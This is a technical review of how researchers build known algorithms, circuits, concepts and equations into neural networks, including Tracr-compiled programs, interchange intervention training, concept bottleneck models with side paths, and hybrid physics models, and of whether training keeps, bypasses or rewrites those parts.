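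| Task | Original | Best learned | Best devised by hand | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read one array element | 6 | 4 | 4 | 37% |
| Add 1 to every element | 40 | 16 | 34 | 84% |
| Swap two elements | 10 | 6 | 6 | 27% |
| Find the k-th item in a list | 18 | 11 | 10 | 19% |
| Add two numbers | 20 | 9 | 6 | 12% |
| Sort an array | 38 | 18 | 9.5 | 74% |

The networks turned the supplied algorithm into a different one during training, rather than keeping or bypassing it. The original addition program counted up one step at a time, so larger numbers took longer. After training, the time no longer depended on the numbers. For adding 1 to every element, training found a method that outperformed the researchers' own by writing to several memory cells at once, each with some probability. This method gave the right answer with a confidence of about 0.9, compared with 1 for an exact program.

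Some of these changes made the algorithm less general. The original program for reading an array element worked for any position. In the training data the position was always the same, so the learned program could store it as a constant instead of looking it up. That is correct on the training data but wrong for any other position, which makes it a shortcut in the sense of the previous section. For finding the k-th item in a list, some learned programs worked only for the values of k they had trained on, and others worked for any k.

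The loss penalised the original program for being slow, and the researchers had softened the program so that it could change. The results therefore don't show that gradient descent tends to rewrite correct algorithms. Even under these conditions, most runs failed on four of the six tasks, and the learned programs for harder tasks often still contained useless instructions. Bunel and colleagues attribute this to the small, local changes that gradient descent makes, since getting from one working program to another may require several changes at once. A designer who loads an exact routine and never penalises its running time should see much less rewriting, though the experiments did not test this.

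### Holding part of a circuit in place

Designers can also supply part of a circuit and watch how the rest forms. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) did this with small transformers. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, it predicts B after the next A.

The transformers had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. Each input sequence consisted of an image and its label, a second image and its label, and a repeat of one of the images. The network had to give the repeated image's label. Since the labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, the network could not memorise them.

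The circuit that solves this task works in three stages:

- A head in the first layer copies information about each image to the position of the label that follows it.
- A head in the second layer compares the final image with this information and finds the matching label.
- The same second-layer head copies that label to the output.

Without any help, the networks were stuck for a while at 50% accuracy, choosing between the two labels at random, and then improved rapidly to 99.99%.

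The researchers then used a method they call clamping. Throughout training, they held selected activations at the values a perfect circuit would produce, while gradient descent adjusted everything else. For these experiments they left only one head active in the second layer.

| What the researchers held in place | How the rest learned |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A plateau, then a rapid improvement over about 200,000 iterations |
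| One first-layer head's attention to the previous position | Much the same |
| The whole first stage | A sharper improvement, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | A short plateau, then an improvement over about 50,000 iterations |
| The first stage and copying the label | Close to a smooth curve |
| Finding the matching label, including the first stage | A smooth curve with no plateau |

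A simplified version of their mathematical model explains why supplying some stages speeds up the others. Suppose the output is the product of three weights, a, b and c, and the correct output is 1. With half the squared error as the loss, gradient descent changes a at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \eta\, b\, c\,(1 - abc)$$

For the same error, a learns a hundredth as fast when b and c are both 0.1 as when both are 1. All three weights start small, so each slows the others' learning, which produces the plateau. If the designer supplies b and c at their final values, a can learn at full speed from the start. The two-route network in the previous section has the opposite effect, because its signals add up and each route reduces the error left for the other. A supplied part should therefore speed up learning in the layers that work with it and slow down learning in a route that could replace it.

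In another experiment, Singh and colleagues froze the first layer of a trained network and trained a new second layer on top of it. The second layer learned much faster when the first layer came from a network with the same random starting weights as the new network than when it came from one with different starting weights. All of these first layers worked correctly, but each wrote its results along different directions in the residual stream, and the second layer had to learn which directions to read. This is some of the most direct evidence that a correct part can be hard to use because of how it represents its output.

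Holding a part in place can also hinder learning. When the researchers forced all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous position, learning slowed severely. They suspect that this stopped some of the heads from helping to copy labels, as they normally would.

In the ordinary network, where all the second-layer heads were free, many became induction heads, although any one of them could learn the task alone. The head that learned fastest alone also became the strongest when they all trained together, as one would expect if the heads compete to reduce the same error. Removing this head from the finished network lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Removing all the other second-layer heads instead left accuracy at about 98%. Someone who ran only the first test could easily have concluded that the head hardly mattered.

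Because the clamps stayed on throughout training, the learning curves show how a supplied part affects the rest of a circuit, but not whether a network would keep using that part if it weren't clamped.

### Arithmetic written in after training

Sah added arithmetic circuits to Granite and Qwen after the models had finished training and connected the circuits to the output by hand, so the models did not have to learn to use them. Two features of the design made the circuits effective immediately.

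Granite's residual stream is a list of 2,560 numbers for each token. Sah added 1,140 more for the circuit and set the weights between the old numbers and the new ones to zero, so the language model cannot overwrite the circuit's intermediate results and the circuit does not disturb the language model's. The two still share a step that rescales the whole list, so Sah added a correction for it.

Making room for the routine within Granite's original width of 2,560 numbers worked much worse. The model still got 97.5% of the arithmetic right, but its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 14.3 to over 1,700. The Tracr-Injection method also makes room within the existing width, but then trains the model to recover its language ability.

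The circuits also have a forced readout. A language model scores every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. When a circuit detects a sum it can handle, it adds a large amount to the correct token's score. In the cases Sah traced, this was at least 66 units on a logarithmic scale, which multiplies the token's odds by more than 10²⁸ and leaves any other answer with practically no chance. When there is no suitable sum, the circuit adds nothing, as was the case for all 10,400 test prompts outside its range.

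A control shows that the circuits were responsible for the improvement. Sah widened both models by the same amount but left the circuits inactive.

| Model | Original | Wider, circuit inactive | Wider, circuit active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 24.7% | 24.7% | 96.7% |
| Qwen | 73.7% | 73.3% | 99.7% |

This is the ablation that the compiled image experiments lacked. On these arithmetic problems, the models' extra accuracy disappears when the circuit does.

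The forced readout controls only the tokens of the answer. After the last digit, the circuit switches off and the language model generates the rest of the text. Qwen gave seven wrong answers in a set of 1,200 problems, and in all seven the circuit had produced the right number before the language model added more digits. For example, given "10+ -8=", the circuit produced 2 and the language model added a 0.

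The language model also has to use the circuit's result in any further reasoning, and this went wrong with an early version of the Granite circuit. Granite normally processes numbers in chunks of up to three digits, but the circuit wrote its answers one digit at a time. On 60 school mathematics problems, the number of correct solutions fell from 41 to 22. In 18 of the 19 problems that Granite newly got wrong, the circuit's arithmetic was exact, but Granite misread the unfamiliar digits or rejected them. After the circuit correctly worked out that 5 × 250 is 1250, Granite continued with "Wait, that's wrong". The unmodified Granite responded the same way when Sah gave it 1250 as four separate digits. When Sah changed the circuit to write in Granite's usual chunks, the score rose to 42.

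Sah did no training after adding the circuits, so it is still unknown whether these two models would keep using the circuits if training could change the connections.

A language model with a built-in arithmetic circuit would probably rely on it for ordinary sums, at least at first. The circuit already makes the correct token almost certain, so those examples would produce almost no gradient to train the rest of the model to do arithmetic. Training on text where something other than the answer follows the equals sign would be a harder test. The circuit would still force the answer, so the loss would be very large and gradient descent would strongly push toward weakening the circuit's readout.

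## Language models trained to adopt a known algorithm

A designer can train a language model to build an algorithm in its weights, rather than writing circuits into a finished model by hand, as Sah did. The designer writes the algorithm as a program, runs it on the training examples, and adjusts the model until its internal values match the program's.

### Programs for transformers

Much of this work uses RASP, a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav published in 2021. Its operations correspond to things a transformer can do. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. A select-aggregate operation chooses some positions and averages their values, as an attention head does. For example, to compute what fraction of the letters so far are x, a RASP program marks each x as 1 and every other letter as 0, then averages the marks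 up to the current position. For "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the fractions are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

When *Tracr* compiles this program into transformer weights, the marking step becomes an MLP layer and the averaging step becomes an attention head. Each variable gets its own directions in the residual stream. In this example, the stream has 14 dimensions, including one for the marks and one for the fractions.

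Compiled models keep their variables in separate dimensions, which trained networks rarely do, so the Tracr paper also used gradient descent to compress compiled models into smaller residual streams. Training could change only the matrix that translates between the small stream and the original one, and the loss penalised any difference from the original model's values at each layer. Even so, the compressed version of a model that sorts numbers apparently stored each number's target position as the size of a single value, whereas the original used a separate dimension for each position. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had a similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's, where 1 is a perfect match.

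### Three algorithms in GPT-2

In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) trained GPT-2 large, a 2019 OpenAI language model, to carry out three compiled programs. The first adds two whole numbers, the second counts the x's in a string of x's and y's, and the third checks whether brackets match. In the bracket task, each type of bracket must balance but different types may cross, so "[(])" is correct.

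The training loss has three parts with equal weight:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + L_{\text{ALG}} + L_{\text{KL}}$$

- $L_{\text{CE}}$ penalises wrong answers on the task.
- $L_{\text{ALG}}$ penalises differences between GPT-2's internal values and the program's. A linear map, trained at the same time, translates GPT-2's residual stream into the compiled model's stream, and the loss compares the two after each layer of the compiled model.
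- $L_{\text{KL}}$ penalises changes in GPT-2's predictions on ordinary web text, so that it keeps its general abilities.

These terms alone would allow a bypass. GPT-2 could hold a perfect copy of the program's variables in one part of its stream and work out the answer in another. Vergara-Browne and Soto therefore changed the stream during training, after the last layer that the algorithm loss covers. They kept the part that the linear map reads, p, and replaced the remainder with the remainder from another example in the batch:

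$$h' = p + (h_{\text{other}} - p_{\text{other}})$$

If one example is 211 + 123 and the other is 45 + 30, the model must finish the first sum using the program's variables from the first example and everything else from the second, so anything it computed outside those variables comes from the wrong sum.

On new examples of the kind it had trained on, the model scored 95.0% on addition, 99.2% on counting and 99.9% on brackets. A model fine-tuned in the ordinary way, without the algorithm loss or the replacement step, scored 99.7%, 99.8% and 100%. Neither method noticeably harmed the model's predictions on other text.

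To test whether the model used the program's variables, Vergara-Browne and Soto added noise to the directions that held the program's answer in the bracket task. At every noise level, this reduced accuracy more than adding noise to the same number of random directions, so the model does use the answer directions. But because these directions hold the program's final answer, the test provides little evidence about whether the model reached that answer by the program's steps. A swap test on an intermediate variable, such as the number of open brackets, would be more informative.

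The researchers then tried inputs unlike the training examples. The compiled programs can handle only some of these, because the researchers compiled them for limited input lengths and sets of symbols.

| Task | New inputs | Can the compiled program do it? | Trained on the algorithm | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | Correct strings with the last bracket removed | Yes | 96.6% | 75.3% |
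| Brackets | Up to three times the training length | No | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Brackets | A fourth type of bracket | No | 99.1% | 84.3% |
| Addition | A carry through every digit | Yes | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Addition | Four-digit numbers | No | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| Addition | Decimals | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Counting | Only x's | Yes | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Counting | Every y replaced by z | Yes | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| Counting | Up to three times the training length | No | 2.8% | 3.5% |

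The model failed on four-digit sums, but a model that had adopted the addition program exactly would fail too, because the researchers compiled the program for at most three digits. Sums with carries, such as 299 + 1, are a fairer test because the program gets all of them right. The model got fewer than half right. The clearest case is replacing y with z. The counting program ignores every letter except x, so a model that ran it would still score about 99% after the change.

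The bracket results are much better, but they are weaker evidence than they look that the model adopted the compiled program. The model did well on long strings the program can't process, so it must have learned something more general. In the one bracket test the program can do, the right answer is always "no", which would favour any model that leans toward "no". Each figure also comes from a single training run.

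A model can therefore represent an algorithm's variables and use them to produce its answers without having adopted the algorithm. Vergara-Browne and Soto suspect that their model stops representing the program's variables correctly on very unfamiliar inputs.

### What the training examples leave open

The algorithm loss checks the program's values only on the training examples, and other methods can produce the same values there. In the counting task, a model could subtract the number of y's from the length of the string. This gives the right count for every string of x's and y's, but not for strings that contain a z.

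In *ALTA*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) studied this problem under conditions nearly ideal for the supplied algorithm. ALTA is a language similar to RASP that adds loops and describes each MLP layer as a list of if-then rules. They compiled an ALTA program into all of a transformer's weights except those of the MLP layers, then trained the MLP weights to reproduce the program's values at every step. The task was parity, deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Training strings had up to 20 digits, and test strings had 21 to 40.

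They compared three correct programs:

- The first counts the 1s and looks up whether the count is odd. The trained network handled longer strings as long as they had no more 1s than the training strings. No training example determines what the lookup should return for 21.
- The second goes through the string one position at a time, using numbered positions. The trained network failed on every longer string, because nothing in training had set the weights for position 21.
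- The third does the same but refers to each position only as the one to the left of the next. The trained network worked at every length tested.

Compiled directly, all three programs scored 100% on the same test.

Shaw and colleagues call a program minimal for a training set if removing any rule, or any condition from a rule, would change its output on some training example. They prove that if a program is not minimal, some of its compiled weights can change without affecting any prediction on the training set. In the parity experiments, each trained network generalised the same way as the minimal version of its program. The proof also implies that when an algorithm is loaded as starting weights, further training may not preserve rules that the new examples never use.

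A designer can therefore check a program before training by removing everything the training set does not require and testing what remains. Shaw and colleagues wrote an addition program that passes this check, because sums of up to three digits are enough to determine a version that adds numbers of any length. The addition program in Tracr-Injection, by contrast, had a three-digit limit built in.

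They also trained networks on the answers alone, and these behaved like the program that counts and looks up. That program needs 31 rules in its minimal form, compared with only 7 for the third program, but it uses one layer, while the others use one layer per digit. In this case at least, training favoured the shallower method over the one with fewer rules.

Transformers also generalize to longer inputs more easily on some tasks than on others. The leading theory links this to whether a task has a program in a restricted form of RASP. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) trained transformers on strings of up to 200 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed high on tasks that can be expressed in C-RASP, a counting version of RASP, and fell steadily with length on the others. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling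 Transformers to RASP* (2026) found that models that succeed on longer inputs often contain simple RASP programs, although they had learned them from examples.

Vergara-Browne and Soto suggest that this kind of difference could explain why bracket matching generalised best. Ordinary fine-tuning already reached 88.6% on long bracket strings, so the task probably suits transformers whether or not anyone supplies the algorithm. Bracket matching also has only two possible answers, whereas counting longer strings requires numbers that were never answers in training. The theory doesn't settle the matter. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes the C-RASP framework as the most predictive available, but notes that no general way exists to compute how long the training examples must be.

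### Making the swap test part of training

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* introduced interchange intervention training, which uses the swap test as a training objective. The designer assigns each variable of the algorithm to a set of activations. Training then penalises the network if its answer after a swap differs from the algorithm's answer after the same swap. The network therefore has to use each variable's value correctly as well as represent it.

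A network with two internal values shows the difference. It should answer "true" only if both of its inputs are true. With true as 1 and false as 0, it computes

$$h_1 = 0.45\,x_1 + 0.05\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$$

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. For two true inputs the sum is 1.05, and for every other input it is at most 0.55, so the network is always right. The designer wants h₁ to represent the first input and h₂ the second. But if h₁ comes from the input (true, false) and h₂ from (false, true), the sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and the answer is "false", although both values should now mean "true". The network had relied on a little of each input leaking into the other value. It failed 6 of the 32 possible swaps. A single training update on one failed swap corrected all six and left the ordinary answers unchanged.

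The researchers also tested the method on images of four handwritten digits in a grid. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. They kept certain digits out of certain positions in the training images, such as 1, 2 and 3 in the top right, to test whether networks had learned the general rule.

| Training method | Correct test answers | Correct test swaps |
|---|---|---|
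| Ordinary training | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary training, with the digits made readable by a probe | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Extra images made by exchanging quarters of existing ones | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Interchange intervention training, with the digits made readable | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| Interchange intervention training, with no swaps between positions | 0.1% | 16.9% |

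All of these networks scored over 99% on the training images. Making the digits readable did not help by itself, which fits the difference between values that can be read from a network and values it uses. Swap training has limits too, since the network in the last row passed 99.5% of swaps on the training images but failed the test almost completely. The successful version of swap training also moved values between positions, for example putting a 2 from the bottom left into the top right, which gave the network combinations that the training images lacked. As with parity, the network learned the general rule only when training covered the cases that determine it.

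The researchers fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, to decide how two sentences are related. Extra training examples alone made its answers almost perfect, but it still failed most of the swaps. Interchange intervention training brought both scores close to 100% when the researchers assigned the variable to a middle or later layer. The method did less well on instructions for moving around a grid. Even when combined with readable variables, it produced exactly the right actions for only 14.7% of commands that required new directions and 25.8% of those that required new lengths.

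### Penalising the other routes

Interchange intervention training never swaps the parts of the network that the designer has not assigned to a variable, so those parts can still do some of the computation. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that should compute 3x + 2 using only one of its three parts. The assigned part might pass x along while a later part multiplies it by 3. The output would still follow every swap of the assigned part, so the network would pass the test even though the multiplication happens elsewhere.

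Their strict version of the method adds a second kind of swap. It replaces the value of an unassigned part with its value on another input and penalises any change in the answer:

$$L_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\left(y_b,\; \hat{y}_b^{\,(u \leftarrow s)}\right)$$

Here $y_b$ is the correct answer for input b, and the second term is the network's answer for b when the unassigned part u is set to its value on input s.

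Gupta and colleagues wanted realistic networks with known algorithms to test methods for finding algorithms inside networks. Compiled models are poor test cases because most of their weights are zero. They trained 86 small transformers, 85 of them from Tracr programs, and gave them extra attention heads that the algorithms didn't need. They trained the 16 main models until they passed every swap test on held-out examples, for both assigned and unassigned parts. When they trained the same models without the strict penalty, swapping unassigned parts often changed the answers.

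This is the strongest evidence in this line of work that a designer can make a network rely on a chosen algorithm and on nothing else. But the network passes the swaps partly because it was trained on them, so other kinds of ablation are a useful check. Replacing each part with its average value again showed that only the assigned parts affected the answers. Setting parts to zero showed that some unassigned parts affected them too. The strict penalty allows an unassigned part to contribute a constant amount, which averaging preserves and zeroing removes. Gupta and colleagues accept that the intended circuits may not be the whole explanation, though they note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

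The penalty also constrains unassigned parts only on inputs like those in training. Each network is very small and performs a single task, so it contains little else that could compete with the algorithm.

### What fine-tuning leaves in place

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens to the old ability when a model that has adopted an algorithm is later trained for something else. The researchers took models that Tracr had compiled to count a particular letter, and small transformers that had learned to count letters from examples, and fine-tuned them to count a different letter.

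In some of the fine-tuning data, the numbers of a's and b's always differed by the same amount. If every string has one more b than a, a model that can already count a's can get the number of b's by adding 1. This shortcut uses the old routine but fails on strings where the two counts are unrelated. Models that had rarely counted b's before fine-tuning took the shortcut and lost their ability to report the number of a's.

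The old ability to count a's survived fine-tuning. When Jain and colleagues used a small learning rate (the size of the training steps), removing 5 to 15 neurons restored most of the accuracy on a's and reduced accuracy on b's. They chose these neurons because removing them helped the old task, but removing so few would hardly have been enough if fine-tuning had erased the counter. Probes could also still read the number of a's. Jain and colleagues describe the change as a "wrapper", a thin learned layer that alters how the model uses the old routine's result.

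They then trained the models to count a's again. Models that had often counted b's before fine-tuning recovered within 100 to 1,000 updates, and those that had rarely done so took about 3,000. A comparison model that had originally learned to count b's needed 4,500 updates and a larger learning rate to learn to count a's.

The researchers found a similar pattern in language models trained on simple children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them on twists again. The table compares the fine-tuned model that wrote the fewest twists at the larger of two learning rates with a control model that had never trained on stories with twists.

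| Updates on stories with twists | Fine-tuned model | Control model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

Both models started with the same share of twists, so their behaviour alone would not have revealed that one had kept the ability.

Fine-tuning sometimes changes the original routine. The compiled counter normally attends only to the letter it counts. It continued to do so after fine-tuning with a small learning rate, but its attention pattern changed when the learning rate was larger and there was no fixed difference between the counts to exploit. *Augmenting Language Models With Composable Differentiable Libraries* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which researchers wrote correct logical reasoning into BERT's weights and gradient descent immediately moved the weights away from it. In the paper's own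 experiments, Llama 3.2 learned to use a frozen calculator perfectly but sorted only 33% to 37% of strings correctly with a frozen sorting program.

Later work on trained language models supports only part of the wrapper account. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* found that connections changed mostly in the middle layers of a circuit. The early layers changed very little, as one would expect if new behaviour builds on old abilities, but the circuit was still reorganised more than the removal of a few neurons would suggest.

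*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested whether later training changes how a model uses written reasoning. The researchers gave an earlier and a later version of the same model each other's reasoning on 100 addition problems. The reasoning clearly affected the answers, but they found no reliable evidence that the later training had changed how strongly the model responded to one version's reasoning compared with the other's. They also failed to locate and transfer the carrying step inside the network, so they could not tell whether the addition routine itself had changed.

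## Models that can use the supplied part or go past it

Some designers build a layer of labelled concepts or a physics equation into a model, expect that part to explain only some of the data, and add an ordinary trainable network to cover the rest. Training then determines how much each part contributes to the output. Because the designers know where both parts are, they can measure these contributions more directly than in most networks.

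### Concept bottleneck models

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. One network takes an input, such as a photo of a bird, and scores each concept on a fixed list, such as "black wings". A second network, often a single layer, predicts the species from those scores alone. A user can read and correct the scores. If the model has missed the black wings, the user sets that score to 1 and reruns the second network.

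The designers supply the list of concepts and a label for each concept in each training example, and the model has to learn to recognise them. If both networks train together, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{concepts}}$$

where λ sets how much mistakes about the concepts count. Designers can also train the networks separately, using the true concept labels as the second network's input.

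The second network in such a model receives only the concept scores, but those scores can carry other information. Each score can take any value between 0 and 1, and a concept prediction counts as correct if the score is on the right side of 0.5, so the exact value can encode something else without making the prediction wrong.

### How a concept score can carry the answer

Leakage occurs when a concept's score carries information about the answer that the concept itself does not provide. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, illustrate it with a task that has two concepts, where the answer is "yes" if at least one of them is present. Suppose a model has learned these scores for concept 1:

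| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Correct answer | Score for concept 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | No | 0.1 |
| Absent | Present | Yes | 0.4 |
| Present | Absent | Yes | 0.9 |
| Present | Present | Yes | 0.9 |

The score is on the correct side of 0.5 in every row. But the second network can also get every answer right by outputting "yes" whenever the score is above 0.25, without using concept 2.

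The problem appears when a user corrects the scores. Concept 1 is absent in the second row, so the user replaces 0.4 with 0. The answer then changes from a correct "yes" to a wrong "no". A swap test also detects the leak. Moving the 0.4 from the second row into the first row changes that row's answer to "yes", although concept 1 is absent in both rows.

Parisini and colleagues measure this kind of leakage as

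$$\text{leakage}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer, and $I$ is how much of that uncertainty is removed by knowing either the model's score $\hat{c}_i$ or the true concept $c_i$. If the four rows are equally common, knowing whether concept 1 is present removes 38% of the uncertainty and knowing the score removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.62.

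The problem can't be detected from accuracy. On images of coloured three-dimensional shapes, Parisini and colleagues trained one model with λ = 0.1 and another with λ = 0.01. Both got 100% of the concepts and answers right. They then replaced all the models' concept scores with the true values. The model with λ = 0.1 did as well as a second network trained on true concepts, but the one with λ = 0.01 fell 67 percentage points short.

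Raising λ reduced leakage in the experiments but never eliminated it, and values above about 10 often interfered with learning the task. Designers can prevent leakage by training the two networks separately and rounding every score to 0 or 1, but the model then cannot make up for a concept missing from the list.

### Why designers add side paths

A side path gives the model another way to get that missing information by carrying extra, unlabelled numbers from the input to the network that produces the answer. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, using photos from 100 classes, with 20 broad groups of five classes each as the concepts. A model that always recognised the group but had to guess among its five classes would get only 20% right. Their model scored 11% without a side path and 60% with one.

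They also trained models to identify 200 bird species. Here the concepts were sufficient, because every image of a species had the same concept labels. They then replaced the concept scores with the true values or with another image's scores, and separately replaced the side path's values with random ones.

| Model | Normal accuracy | True concepts | Another image's concepts | Random side path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
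| No side path | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
| Side path | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Side path, with a penalty for repeating the concepts | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |

The model with an ordinary side path almost completely bypassed its concepts. It still identified 75% of the birds when given another bird's concepts, but only 4% when its side path was random. A likely reason is that the side path learns from errors in the answer, so it can come to represent the species in whatever form the last layer reads most easily, while the concept labels are fixed. Unreliable concepts don't explain the bypass, because the last layer was trained on the true concept labels.

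Correcting the concepts did raise this model's accuracy from 79% to 93%, which alone would look like good evidence of reliance. Presumably the true concepts settled cases in which the side path did not clearly favor an answer, while wrong concepts seldom outweighed it when it did. Designers who test a model only by correcting its concepts can therefore overestimate how much it depends on them.

The penalty in the last row discourages the side path from carrying information that the concepts already contain. It made the model depend far more on the concepts, but setting the side path to random values still cut its accuracy from 76% to 44%.

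### Cutting the side path off from the input

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, argue that designers should limit how much a model uses the side path, regardless of what information the path contains. A side path that copies every concept does no harm if the last stage ignores it, while a path that shares no information with the concepts can still determine the answer.

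They write the probability of answer y for input x as

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c,z} p(c \mid x)\; p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid c, z)$$

where c stands for the concepts and z for the side path. To cut the side path off from the input, they replace $p(z \mid x)$ with a distribution $p(z)$ that is the same for every input. For example, the side path can always deliver its average value over the training data. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs whose prediction stays the same after this change:

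$$\text{SIS} = \Pr\left(\text{prediction with the side path} = \text{prediction with it cut off}\right)$$

If 600 of 1,000 test predictions stay the same, the estimated score is 60%. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an estimate is likely to be from the true score. With n test examples, the 95% margin is

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

For n = 1,000 this is about 4.3 percentage points, so the interval runs from 55.7% to 64.3%. Debot and Marra give 58% to 62%, but an interval that narrow would require about 4,600 examples by this formula.

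The score also needs a baseline. Suppose a model uses only its side path, and not its concepts, and answers "yes" to 70% of inputs. With the side path cut off, it gives every input the same answer. If that answer is "yes", the model still scores 70%.

Debot and Marra tested five types of model on two tasks. In the first, the models judged traits such as whether a person in a photo is young, using concepts such as hair colour that do not fully determine the answer. In the second, they added two handwritten digits, with the identities of the digits as the concepts, which fully determine the sum. Debot and Marra rounded the concept scores to 0 or 1 so that the scores could not leak extra information.

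Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even in the addition task when their last stage was a neural network that could have learned to add from the concepts alone. As with the two-weight network, the loss did not favor the supplied route over others.

Debot and Marra then added a penalty for any difference between the model's predictions with and without the side path. In the addition task, the models with a neural last stage then avoided the side path and remained highly accurate. On the photos, using the side path less generally reduced accuracy, because the concepts were incomplete. The reduction could be small, and for a model with a linear last stage, accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%. Many of that model's largest weights for judging youth had been on unlabelled side-path values, but with the penalty they were on concepts such as grey hair.

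Another remedy is to switch off the side path at random during training, so that the model sometimes has to work without it. This raised the score less than the penalty did.

### A last stage that is too weak

The penalty did not solve the addition task for models with a linear last stage. They were either accurate and completely dependent on the side path, or independent of it and very inaccurate. Debot and Marra explain this with exclusive or (XOR), where the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear stage says "yes" when $w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + b$ is positive, so it would need weights that meet four conditions:

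- $b < 0$, when neither concept is present
- $w_1 + b > 0$, when only the first is present
- $w_2 + b > 0$, when only the second is present
- $w_1 + w_2 + b < 0$, when both are present

Adding the second and third conditions shows that $w_1 + w_2 + 2b$ must be positive. Adding the first and fourth shows that it must be negative, so no weights can work.

The concepts contain all the necessary information, but the linear last stage cannot combine them correctly. A side path lets the model compute "the first concept without the second" and "the second without the first", so the last stage only has to add the results. Penalising the side path therefore removes a computation that the model needs.

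A stronger last stage can fix this. One of the five model types applies logical rules learned during training. It should have been able to add the digits from the concepts, but it failed to learn suitable rules. When Debot and Marra supplied it with rules from a decision tree, it became almost perfectly accurate and hardly depended on the side path.

### When the list of concepts is incomplete

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is desirable because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If an animal classifier's list lacks "scales", for example, a strict bottleneck may be unable to identify reptiles reliably. The paper counts side paths as a form of leakage. It calls leakage benign if the extra information fills in what the concepts lack and each concept's own information stays where a user can change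 it.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term for the model's errors when all its concepts have their true values:

$$L_{\text{int}} = \text{average of } L_{\text{answer}}\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)$$

Here g produces the concepts and any extra information, f predicts the answer, and $C := c$ means replacing the concepts with their true values. The argument is that if the correct concepts are available, learning to read them is simpler than recreating them in the side path. The side path can then specialise in information the concepts lack.

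The main test used bird photos with only 22 concepts. A strict model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with the extra loss term and 500 unlabelled side-path values identified 73.3%, and it recognised the concepts almost as well. Correcting its concepts improved its answers further.

The two models also shared, on average, 4.31 of the five concepts with the largest weights for each species. Two strict models with different random starting weights shared about as many, 4.45. Without the extra loss term, the side-path model shared only 2.01 with the strict one.

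These results are strong evidence that a strict bottleneck can greatly reduce accuracy. They are weaker evidence that the concepts drive the model's answers, since 500 side-path values with small weights can add up to a large effect. The bird model of Zabounidis and colleagues also benefited from corrections and had a last layer trained on true concepts, yet wrong concepts barely affected it. Giving the model another bird's concepts would be a more direct test.

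Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. If the model encodes this information in the tumour's aggressiveness score, a doctor who corrects the score may erase it. A benign side path would preserve the information and probably lead to a better recommendation than a strict model's, but the doctor still could not see that the recommendation depended on whether the cancer had spread. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a strict model would be less accurate and explain no more.

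### A physics equation with a neural correction

Scientists face a similar choice when they combine an equation with a neural network. Suppose the true acceleration of a pendulum is −4 sin θ − 0.2v, where θ is its angle, v is its angular speed, and the second term is friction. A designer knows the form of the gravity term but not its strength, k, and has no equation for friction. The model is therefore

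$$\text{acceleration} = -k \sin\theta + N(\theta, v)$$

where N is a neural network that trains together with k. A flexible enough network can make up for any value of k:

| k | What the network has to learn |
|---|---|
| 4 | −0.2v |
| 1 | −3 sin θ − 0.2v |
| 0 | −4 sin θ − 0.2v |
| 9 | 5 sin θ − 0.2v |

All four versions make the same predictions and have the same loss. With k = 4, each part does its intended job. With k = 0, the network has bypassed the equation completely. With k = 9, the equation's pull is too strong, and the network cancels more than half of it.

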